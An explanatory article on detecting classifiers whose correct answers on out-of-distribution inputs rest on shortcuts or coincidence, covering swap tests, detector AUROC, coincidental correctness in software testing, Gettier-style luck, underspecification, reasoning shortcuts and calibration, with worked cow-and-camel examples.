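# Detecting classifiers that are right on out-of-distribution inputs only by coincidence

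## What it means to be right by coincidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It is right by coincidence when it gives an input the correct label for a reason that has no bearing on the label. For example, a classifier trained to separate cows from camels may label a photograph "cow" because the animal is standing on grass. If the animal is a cow, the prediction counts as correct in any measure of accuracy, and the fault shows only when the classifier is given a photograph of a cow on sand. *Model Science* (2025) uses the common name for such predictions, "right for the wrong reason". Researchers have also studied them under the names shortcut learning, spurious correlation and, in software engineering, coincidental correctness.

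### Outputs and unfamiliar inputs

For each input, a typical classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With logits of 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier answers with the most probable class, and that class's probability is its confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 88 of every 100 answers given with 0.88 confidence are right. The classifier's route to an answer is the set of features and internal steps it used to reach it, and different routes can produce the same probabilities.

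An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which the source can differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but still belong to classes the classifier knows, as with a cow in fog or in a pencil sketch. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier doesn't know. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) puts the distinction in terms of an image's attributes, some of which fix its category while others can vary freely without changing it. For cows and camels, anatomy fixes the category, while the ground underfoot can vary.

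A classifier can be right by coincidence on an out-of-distribution input only under covariate shift. If the cow-and-camel classifier is shown a horse, both of its possible answers are wrong. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) describes images of unseen classes as ones that "cannot be classified correctly", and Yang and colleagues hold that a model should make no prediction on them. Most work on OOD detection concerns these novel classes. Its terms can mislead newcomers, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, like many others in the field, count a covariate-shifted image as in-distribution since the classifier ought to handle it. A detector that follows this convention is working as intended when it does not flag a cow on unfamiliar terrain.

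Statisticians use "covariate shift" more strictly. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the term means that the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. Cow photographs meet that condition if the input is the whole picture, because the same picture gets the same label in any country, but not if the input is only the ground. The share of grassy pictures that show a cow may be nearly 100% in one region and 80% in another, so a classifier that labels every grassy picture "cow" would be less accurate on those pictures in the second region.

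### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classifying by the object's shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. New images with the same arrangement could not show which rule the network had learned. On images where location no longer predicted the class, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

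What counts as a shortcut depends on what someone wanted the classifier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) found that few of the machine-learning papers it reviewed relied on the statistical definition of a spurious correlation, which is one that is not causal. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a human, or could do harm. These criteria can conflict. A zoologist, for example, may regard habitat as good evidence about a distant animal. Calling an answer right by coincidence therefore requires first deciding which features determine the label.

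Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. In their illustration, one model classifies every training point correctly and every test point wrongly because the spurious correlation has reversed. Coincidentally right answers are most common when the shift is milder, so that the shortcut has weakened but still matches the label most of the time.

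An answer is coincidentally right if it is correct but the classifier reached it by a method that would have given a wrong answer if the shortcut had not matched the label. It is soundly right if it is correct and the classifier reached it by using the features that determine the label.

### Cows, camels and the swap test

Bell and Wang trace the cow-and-camel example to 2018 work on animal recognition and a 2019 paper that retold it. In a hypothetical version with numbers, nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. A new region then supplies 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 80% of each on their usual ground. That makes 400 cows on grass, 100 cows on sand, 400 camels on sand and 100 camels on grass.

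A classifier that uses only the ground, with grass meaning cow and sand meaning camel, gets 800 of 1,000 images right. Another uses only body shape and also gets 800 right, failing on the 200 animals that are lying down or half hidden. An experimenter then swaps grass and sand in every background and leaves the animals unchanged.

| Classifier | Correct before the swap | Correct after the swap |
|---|---|---|
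| Uses only the ground | 800 | 200 |
| Uses only body shape | 800 | 800 |
| Tosses a coin | about 500 | about 500 |

All 800 of the ground classifier's correct answers were right by coincidence, and the swap turned them all into errors. It also turned the 200 earlier errors into correct answers, but these were right by coincidence too. If the shape classifier fails equally often on both kinds of ground, both classifiers gave the same correct answer on 640 of the original photographs. Whether an answer is right by coincidence therefore depends on how the classifier reached it as well as on the answer itself, and inspecting the photograph alone cannot establish it.

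In a swap test, the experimenter changes the suspected shortcut in an input, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The test works only if the experimenter suspects the right feature and can alter it cleanly. If the suspected shortcut is a grass background, for example, a badly pasted replacement may change the answer for reasons unrelated to grass.

A classifier can also use different features for different images. It might use body shape when the animal fills the frame and the ground when the animal is small and distant. Some of its correct answers are then sound and others coincidental, and its overall accuracy does not show what share are coincidental.

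### Cancelling errors and lucky guesses

A classifier can be right by coincidence because its shortcut still matches the label, but also because two errors cancel. Suppose the ground classifier receives an image of a cow on sand in greenish light, and its early layers register the sand as grass. Its rule that grass means cow then gives the correct answer. The shortcut doesn't match the label on this image, but the misreading hides that failure. Something similar may happen in language models that write out their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses mathematical problems in which the written steps contain an error but the final answer is correct, because memorised knowledge compensates for the error. However, the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, in which case the error was never part of the computation that produced it.

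A classifier can also be right by guessing. A random guess succeeds half the time with two classes and once in a thousand with a thousand classes, so guessing matters mainly when there are few classes. Authors also use the term "lucky guess" for other things. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) sorted 500 language-model answers by whether they were correct and whether the internal reasoning was stable. The reasoning was unstable for 400 answers, of which 249 (62%) were correct, and stable for 100, of which 56 (56%) were correct. The paper labelled the 249 correct answers with unstable reasoning "lucky guesses". But if instability indicated guessing, the unstable answers should have been correct less often than the stable ones. Instability may or may not accompany luck, and the study did not establish that the 249 answers were correct by accident.

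Each kind of coincidence calls for a different check. Repeating a run with fresh randomness exposes a guess, and a swap test exposes a shortcut. Detecting errors that cancel out requires examining the intermediate steps.

### How to grade a detector

Much of the relevant research proposes a score and tests how well it identifies a particular kind of case. An OOD detector is a score meant to flag inputs from outside the training distribution, while an error detector is meant to flag wrong answers on any input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) already treated these as separate problems but used the same score, the highest softmax probability, for both.

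The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the estimate is the fraction of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher, with ties counted as one half. Here are eight photographs with invented scores, from a classifier that identifies some animals by their shape and others by the ground.

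| Photograph | Source | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | new region | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | new region | soundly right | 0.7 |
| C | new region | wrong | 0.6 |
| D | new region | coincidentally right | 0.5 |
| E | new region | coincidentally right | 0.4 |
| F | new region | soundly right | 0.3 |
| G | training region | soundly right | 0.2 |
| H | training region | soundly right | 0.1 |

As an error detector, the score has an AUROC of 0.92. The positives are A and C and the negatives are the other six photographs, which gives twelve pairs. A scores higher than all six negatives, and C scores higher than all of them except B, so eleven of the twelve pairs are in order. As an OOD detector, the score has an AUROC of 1, because each of the six photographs from the new region scores higher than both from the training region. Within the new region, however, the score does not separate coincidentally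 right answers from soundly right ones. D and E both score higher than F and lower than B, so two of the four pairs are in order and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

A high AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when positives are rare, as the 2016 baseline paper notes. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are right by coincidence, and at some threshold the detector flags 9 of them and a tenth of the other 990. The user receives 9 true alarms and 99 false ones.

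### Coincidental correctness in software testing

Software engineers call this phenomenon coincidental correctness. *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, by Hierons, describes it as a system producing the expected output "for the wrong reason", and gives the example of a utility bill. A customer buys *w* units of water and *e* units of electricity at basic prices *c*₁ and *c*₂. The charge is *c*₁*w* + *c*₂*e*, but anyone who buys at least *b* units of water gets 20% off the electricity, which makes the charge *c*₁*w* + 0.8*c*₂*e*. If a programmer sets the threshold too high, and a tester tries a customer with exactly *b* units of water and no electricity, the program applies the wrong formula but still prints the right bill, because the formulas differ by 0.2*c*₂*e* and *e* is zero. The test passes no matter how far too high the threshold is. Hierons's remedy is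 to choose inputs on which the right and wrong rules disagree, such as a customer who buys exactly *b* units of water and some electricity. For the ground classifier, a photograph of a cow on sand is such an input.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) lists three conditions for a software failure. The test must reach the defect, the program's internal state must become incorrect there, and the incorrect state must propagate to the output. In weak coincidental correctness, the test reaches the defect but the state stays correct. In strong coincidental correctness, the state becomes incorrect but the error disappears before it reaches the output.

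Their example of the weak form is a program for the median of three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, in which one line returns *y* when it should return *x*. On the input 3, 3, 5, the program executes that line and returns 3, which is correct only because *x* and *y* happen to be equal. This is very nearly a matching shortcut, since the program takes its answer from the wrong variable, which holds the right value on this input. A swap test works here too. If *y* changes from 3 to 2, the median is still 3, but the program returns 2. The strong form resembles cancelling errors. For example, if a defect changes a value from 1 to 4, a later step that takes the remainder after division by three still gives 1.

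Both forms were common in a study of 395 real defects in six Java libraries. Abou Assi and colleagues inserted checks that recorded whether each test reached the defect and whether the program's state went wrong. They counted 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong accidental passes and 56,274 weak ones, or 38 and 60 times the number of failures. One library, Closure, accounts for most of both kinds of accidental pass. Without it, the ratios drop to about 7 and 8.

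The researchers could make these counts because they knew where each defect was and had a repaired version of the program to compare against. A trained classifier has no single line that encodes "grass means cow", and no corrected copy exists. Researchers have partial substitutes. They can plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know how the classifier reaches its answers. Or they can compare new answers with those on a trusted set, a small set of inputs on which the classifier is known to reach its answers in the normal way.

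### Stopped clocks and knowledge

Being right by coincidence is also a problem in the theory of knowledge. On a traditional account, to know something is to hold a justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and similar cases are now called Gettier cases. In a standard one, someone glances at a clock that stopped at 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. The person's belief is true, and clocks are good evidence of the time, but the person does not know the time, because the clock would have shown 8:14 regardless. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) built the traditional account into a classifier that abstains where its training data do not support a class, but Gettier argued that a justified belief can still be true by luck.

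Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies the point to people who rely on a model. His main example is a Covid detector for chest X-rays that depends partly on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, a feature that differed between the sources of the positive and negative training images. If the detector is highly accurate, a doctor who believes its output is relying on a reliable process, which on a "reliabilist" view is enough to justify the belief. The belief is also usually true, but its truth depends partly on how the patient was standing, so the doctor does not know that the diagnosis is correct. Vandenburgh adds a premise that many philosophers accept, that one should believe or act on a claim only if one knows it. It follows that the doctor should not trust the detector, however accurate it is. A reliabilist can reject that premise and reply that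 odd features matter only if they lower accuracy in use.

Vandenburgh notes that the clock comparison is imperfect, because reading a clock is a sound method and the bad luck comes from the environment, whereas the detector's method itself depends on luck. He thinks some models are closer to a legal puzzle about a bus accident. The Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and a court must decide whether that figure alone is enough to hold it liable for a crash. Most people think it isn't, although blaming the company would be correct 80% of the time. The ground classifier fits this comparison, because in the new region 80% of the animals on grass are cows, and its answer "cow" rests on that statistic rather than on anything about the animal.

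Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to make the idea testable. This condition requires that a belief could not easily have been false. A model's output is safe if, in similar situations where the model gives the same output, that output is true. If a model calls a bird on water a gull, an experimenter can put a warbler on the same water. If the model still answers "gull", its original answer was unsafe.

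Safety and soundness overlap but are not the same, as a formula of Vandenburgh's helps show. Let *x* be 1 for a cow's body and 0 for a camel's, and let *y* be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A classifier computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "cow" if *z* exceeds 0.5. A tool that highlights influential features would rightly pick out the ground, yet the classifier is correct on all four combinations of body and ground. Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant feature therefore does not prove that its answer was right by coincidence.

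With the cut-off raised to 1.2, the classifier answers "cow" only for a cow on grass, where *z* is 1.3. It would answer "camel" for the same cow on sand, so the correct answer depended on the grass. The safety condition does not detect this, because it covers only situations with the same output, and whenever this classifier answers "cow" there is a cow. Changing the background exposes the fault, but replacing the cow with a camel on the same grass, as in the test with the gull and the warbler, would not.

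Safety can also fail when the route to the answer is sound. In a well-known thought experiment, a driver passes through countryside full of barn façades and happens to look at one of the few real barns. The driver recognises it by the right features but still does not know that it is a barn, because a façade would have looked the same. On Vandenburgh's account, a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid becomes unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, even for the patients it diagnoses correctly.

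The weakest point in the argument is the word "similar". Vandenburgh shows that distance between images cannot define it, because shifting a patient by a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation. In the SARS case he uses frequency, so an error counts as close if it is likely enough in that hospital. For gulls and warblers he counts the swapped bird as close even if nobody would ever meet it. If one cow in five in a region stands on sand, the ground classifier's correct answers are lucky by both standards. If only one in ten thousand does, they may not be lucky by the frequency standard, but they still are by the other. The definition of "coincidentally right" avoids this dispute because it depends on what the classifier would output if the shortcut and the label did not match, not on how often that happens.

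In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) applies the philosophical idea of luck to language models. Chacón Sartori asked models to choose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and to explain their choices. The choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were right. In one case, a model recommended processing data in batches to reduce delays in fetching it from memory. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. Chacón Sartori calls this epistemic luck. But the experiment compares a choice with the model's explanation of it, not with the route by which the model reached it. A model can choose well on sound grounds and describe them badly, and Chacón Sartori attributes the successes to genuine rules of thumb that the models learned in training.

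## What can be inferred from outputs alone

In the cow-and-camel example, the ground classifier and the shape classifier each get 800 of the 1,000 photographs from the new region right. Suppose they fail on the same 200 photographs because the animals lying down or half hidden are exactly the cows on sand and the camels on grass. Suppose also that both report a confidence of 0.8 on every photograph.

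With only two classes, classifiers that are both wrong about a photograph must give the same wrong answer, so these two agree on all 1,000. Any score computed from their probabilities and the true labels is therefore the same for both. This includes accuracy, confidence and any error detector built from them. Adding the photograph or other classifiers' answers to it makes no difference, because those inputs are also the same for both. So no such score can distinguish the ground classifier, whose 800 correct answers are all coincidental, from the shape classifier, whose 800 are all sound.

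Both classifiers are also perfectly calibrated on this region, since 80% of the answers they give with 0.8 confidence are right. Calibration doesn't depend on how a classifier reaches its answers.

Splitting the results by type of ground makes them more misleading. Both classifiers score 100% on the usual ground and 0% on the unusual ground, so an auditor would reasonably suspect that both use a shortcut. This would be wrong about the shape classifier, which fails on the unusual ground because the animals are hard to see there.

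The example uses a constant confidence of 0.8 only for simplicity. The argument works for any confidences, as long as the two classifiers have the same confidence on each photograph. A particular classifier might still be less confident when it relies on a shortcut, and its confidence would then be informative. But someone would have to establish that by other means, and it might not hold for another classifier.

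### What breaks the tie

Four kinds of additional evidence can separate the two classifiers, and each depends on an assumption.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | Swapping the ground cuts one classifier from 800 right to 200 and leaves the other at 800 | The experimenter suspects the right feature and can change it cleanly |
| New photographs in which ground and animal don't match | The ground classifier fails on a clearly visible cow on sand | Such photographs exist and show the animal well |
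| The network's internal computation | One network responds to the ground and the other to the body | Someone can interpret the computation or intervene on it |
| A trusted set, used together with the internal computation | A new answer involves unusual internal activity | The trusted answers are sound, and a change of route changes the activity |

The original 1,000 photographs already include 200 in which ground and animal don't match, but these 200 don't separate the classifiers because the animals are hard to see. A trusted set can also fail if it consists of cows on grass, because the ground classifier normally uses the shortcut to classify those photographs.

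*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut by how the model behaves on inputs where two features conflict. One feature is a shortcut relative to the other if this behaviour shows that the model wrongly relies on it more.

When collecting such inputs, variety matters more than volume. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed data from several environments, such as different regions. In their linear model, the shortcut in environment *e* equals *μₑY* plus noise, where *Y* is the label. A learner looks for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. If *μₑ* never varies, the shortcut's relation to the label is also the same everywhere, and the learner cannot identify the proper features from any amount of data. By analogy, data from ten regions that each have 80%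 of animals on their usual ground would be no better for this purpose than data from one.

Once the environments differ in enough ways to expose every part of the shortcut, the amount of data needed falls with the square of the difference. If the regions differ twice as much, the learner needs a quarter as many photographs from each. In simulations, the learner identified 20% of the proper features when the difference was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems in which the data contain enough information but, under an unproved hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can extract it. Their results concern how to train a classifier that ignores a shortcut, and they did not count coincidentally right answers.

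### Why training leaves the route open

Ordinary training has the same limitation as a score computed from outputs, because it adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels. If two ways of computing the answer give the same results on the training data, the labels don't favor either one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that perform about equally well on new data from the training source. The paper illustrates the problem with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so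 early case counts can't distinguish them. But at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first pair of values and about 5% under the second.

Fifty copies of an image classifier, trained identically except for the random numbers used, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

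Two classifiers of retinal photographs, again identical except for their random starting weights, also diverged in calibration. Their calibration curves were nearly the same on the four types of camera in the training data but differed markedly on a fifth type.

A language experiment by D'Amour and colleagues came closest to measuring how models reach their answers. They trained 100 models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences whose wording determined the correct answer, but where a stereotype about gender and occupation could also influence the model's answer. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with almost equal accuracy therefore relied on the stereotype to different degrees, although the experiment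 did not identify which correct answers depended on it.

### Why training often favours shortcuts

Underspecification explains why a classifier can learn a shortcut, but not why this happens so often. To find out why, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied deliberately easy tasks in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. In cow-and-camel terms, body shape fully determines the label, the mix of shapes is the same everywhere, and the ground has two values that are unrelated to shape within each class. Earlier explanations don't apply to these tasks because they assumed that the proper feature was incomplete or harder to learn. Nagarajan et al. still found that training favoured the shortcut, for two reasons.

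One reason is called geometric skew. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and uses the sign of the sum as its answer. Its margin on an example is the sum multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), so a positive margin means a correct answer. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If it runs long enough on data that a linear rule can separate, it approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

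On real image data, the researchers observed that separating more examples by shape alone takes larger weights. It is therefore cheaper to use the ground for the majority of animals, which stand on their usual ground, and to use small shape weights for the few that don't. Let *r* be the size of the shape weights needed for that minority divided by the size needed for all the animals. With the two kinds of ground coded as +1 and −1, the ground's weight *w* satisfies

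1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

If *r* is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Swapping the ground then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which turns a correct answer with a margin of 1 into an error. If *r* is 1, the upper bound is zero and the shortcut has no advantage. When *r* is above 0.25, the lower bound is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies on the ground at all.

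The other reason, statistical skew, depends on how often the shortcut, here the ground, matches the label. If it matches in a fraction *p* of the training examples, the first training step changes the ground's weight in proportion to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. With *p* = 0.9 that is 0.8, compared with 1 for a shape feature that always matches. Later steps can correct the ground's weight, but they get smaller as the errors shrink. The ground's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

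To test whether the number of matching examples alone makes a classifier rely more on a shortcut, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a matching shortcut and one with a mismatched shortcut. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, so any extra reliance on the shortcut had to come from the counts. Neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable when the shortcut changed. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how the networks reached individual correct answers. The researchers also expect deep networks to fail in other ways.

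In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which a shortcut matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large as a feature that always matched. The model got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched and about 30% of those where it didn't. It had fitted the mismatched training examples by memorising random noise in the other features, so its correct answers on those examples were unsound too.

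One proposed remedy for shortcut learning is to train for equal margins on all examples. In the linear setting analyzed, with fewer features than examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins must use only the proper feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives a different explanation for shortcuts, that a network may rely on a feature it can learn easily instead of one that predicts the label better.

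### Right answers from wrong symbols

Some networks include an intermediate step that researchers can check against the truth. In visual addition, a neural network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed program adds them, but the training labels give only the sum. In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) call the network "output correct" if the sum is right and "symbol correct" if the digits are right. A network that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s is output correct but not symbol correct.

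Bembenek and Murray give a more extreme example, a network that reads two handwritten bits and reports whether they differ. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its output is still always right, even though it assigns the wrong symbol to every bit. They conclude that output labels alone cannot in general guarantee correct symbols, whatever the architecture, training method or amount of data.

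The errors in the misread digits cancel. If the network also reads the 3 as a 4 beside a correctly read 6, the sum is wrong. The reversed bits never cause a wrong output, so those answers are not coincidental as long as the task stays the same. The fault appears when someone reuses the symbols for another task. If the program instead reports whether both bits are 1, the output is wrong when both bits are 0 and when both are 1.

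*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a mapping from inputs to intermediate concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. It also shows how to count these shortcuts. Let *g* be the true concepts, *β* the fixed rule that turns concepts into a label, and *α* a function from the true concepts to those the network predicts. Every *α* for which *β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) on all the training data fits the labels perfectly, but only the one that leaves the concepts unchanged is correct.

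One task used to study reasoning shortcuts is to decide whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. There are eight possible inputs, and a network can read each as any of the four combinations that give the same answer. That makes 4⁸, or 65,536, readings that fit every label. Only one of them identifies all the bits correctly, and the other 65,535 are reasoning shortcuts. More data can't reduce this number, because the count already assumes that the training set includes every input.

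The researchers tested three training methods on this three-bit task and on visual addition, with every combination of concepts in the training data. They examined 30 nearly perfect networks for each method and task. All the networks for the three-bit task had learned a reasoning shortcut, and so had between 83% and 100% of those for addition. The figure dropped to zero when the networks had to read each bit or digit separately. This restriction rules out most false readings. For instance, a network that applies one rule to all three bits would give wrong answers if it flipped them, because flipping three bits always changes whether the number of ones is odd.

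Reading the digits separately was no longer enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Two of the methods scored above 98 out of 100 on the sums and below 1 on the digits. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that one labelled image of each digit removes the ambiguity in such a task. But labels that remove the ambiguity in principle may not change what a model learns. In the 2023 experiments, adding digit labels alone raised the digit score to at most 21.5, while combining them with two other training penalties brought two of the three methods above 95.

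A second task can also help. The pairs 3, 5 and 4, 4 have the same sum, but their products are 15 and 16. In a small experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to predict sums and products together, and the digit scores rose above 98.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it still stops whenever it should. But an ambulance that used the same network and could pass red lights in an emergency would drive on while people were in the road. The 2023 study also tested real driving scenes, where one method scored 71.4 on the correct actions and 39.4 on the concepts behind them. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

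Checking in advance that a task allows no reasoning shortcuts can be difficult. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. The experiments on reasoning shortcuts directly measured correct outputs that rested on wrong intermediate steps. This was possible because those steps had names and true values, which the internal steps of an ordinary image classifier lack.

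### When either feature is enough

The swap test is harder to interpret when either the shortcut or the proper feature is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" if it detects either a cow's body or grass, and "camel" otherwise. The table compares it with three others that also label a cow on grass correctly.

| Rule for answering "cow" | Same cow on sand | Camel on the same grass |
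|---|---|---|
| Grass | wrong | wrong |
| Cow's body | right | right |
| Either one | right | wrong |
| Both together | wrong | right |

For the "either" classifier, swapping the ground under the cow doesn't change the answer. That answer is not coincidental, because it would have been right without the grass. The classifier is still faulty in how it handles camels. If every animal in the new region is clearly visible to it, it gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs right and fails only on the 100 camels on grass. Swapping the ground in every photograph leaves its 500 correct answers about cows unchanged, but makes all 400 of its correct answers about camels on sand wrong. Those 400 were right by coincidence, since they depended on the absence of grass.

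Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that were each sufficient. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that no single one of these causes is necessary, so the effect remains if any one is removed. In a related case, preemption, one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had been absent. For example, a classifier might check the ground first and examine the animal's body only if it finds no grass. It would identify a cow on grass from the ground alone, but if the experimenter replaced the grass with sand, it would use the body and give the same answer.

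This classifier gives the same answer as the "either" classifier on every possible photograph, so no altered input can distinguish them. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) makes the same point with diagrams of simple neurons, in which systems that behave identically can have different internal causes. This classifier's answer about the cow is not coincidental either, since it stays the same after the swap. Someone who cares only about the step that actually produced the answer could reasonably disagree.

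Access to the internal computation doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that most causal tests of neural networks change a component and observe whether the output changes, so they systematically miss causes when each is sufficient to produce the output on its own. An experimenter who disables the grass detector and the body detector one at a time may conclude that neither matters, even though disabling both together would change the output.

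### How many flags are correct

Detectors that use additional evidence also have a problem with false alarms when coincidental right answers are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 right answers are coincidental, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%.

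The detector may still be worth using. Of the 865 answers it doesn't flag, 10 (1.2%) are coincidental, compared with 5% before flagging. Its flags are a reasonable way to choose answers for a swap test, but a poor basis for rejecting an answer outright.

These figures assume a known number of coincidental answers, which outputs can't provide. In the opening example, all 800 are coincidental for one classifier and none are for the other. If the detector's error rates are known, the number of flags can be used to estimate the number of coincidental answers. With *c* coincidental answers among the 1,000, the expected number of flags is 0.8*c* + 0.1(1,000 − *c*), or 100 + 0.7*c*, so 135 flags give an estimate of 50 for *c*. But if the false-alarm rate in the new region is 13.5% instead of 10%, the detector would raise 135 flags with no coincidental answers.

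## Benchmark studies of confidence and calibration

A classifier's outputs cannot establish how it reached an answer, but low confidence might still be a useful warning. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of classifiers and many kinds of distribution shift. Their benchmarks compare right answers with wrong ones without separating out the coincidental ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about answers that are right by coincidence.

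### Calibration error and temperature scaling

Benchmark studies use the name maximum softmax probability (MSP) for a classifier's confidence, to distinguish it from other scores. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *n* answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|.

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(*B*ₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs of cows and camels.

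| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.06. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.81, the share correct is 0.79, and the ECE drops to 0.02, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets overconfidence in the other two. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence on the bins as a major limitation. It also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and true labels, which needs no bins.

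Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration after training, divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax. The experimenter picks the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples. With logits of 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", a *T* of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. The classifier still predicts "cow", since dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest. Temperature scaling can therefore improve the calibration of a classifier that uses only the ground in the image, without making it use the animal.

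### Withholding uncertain answers

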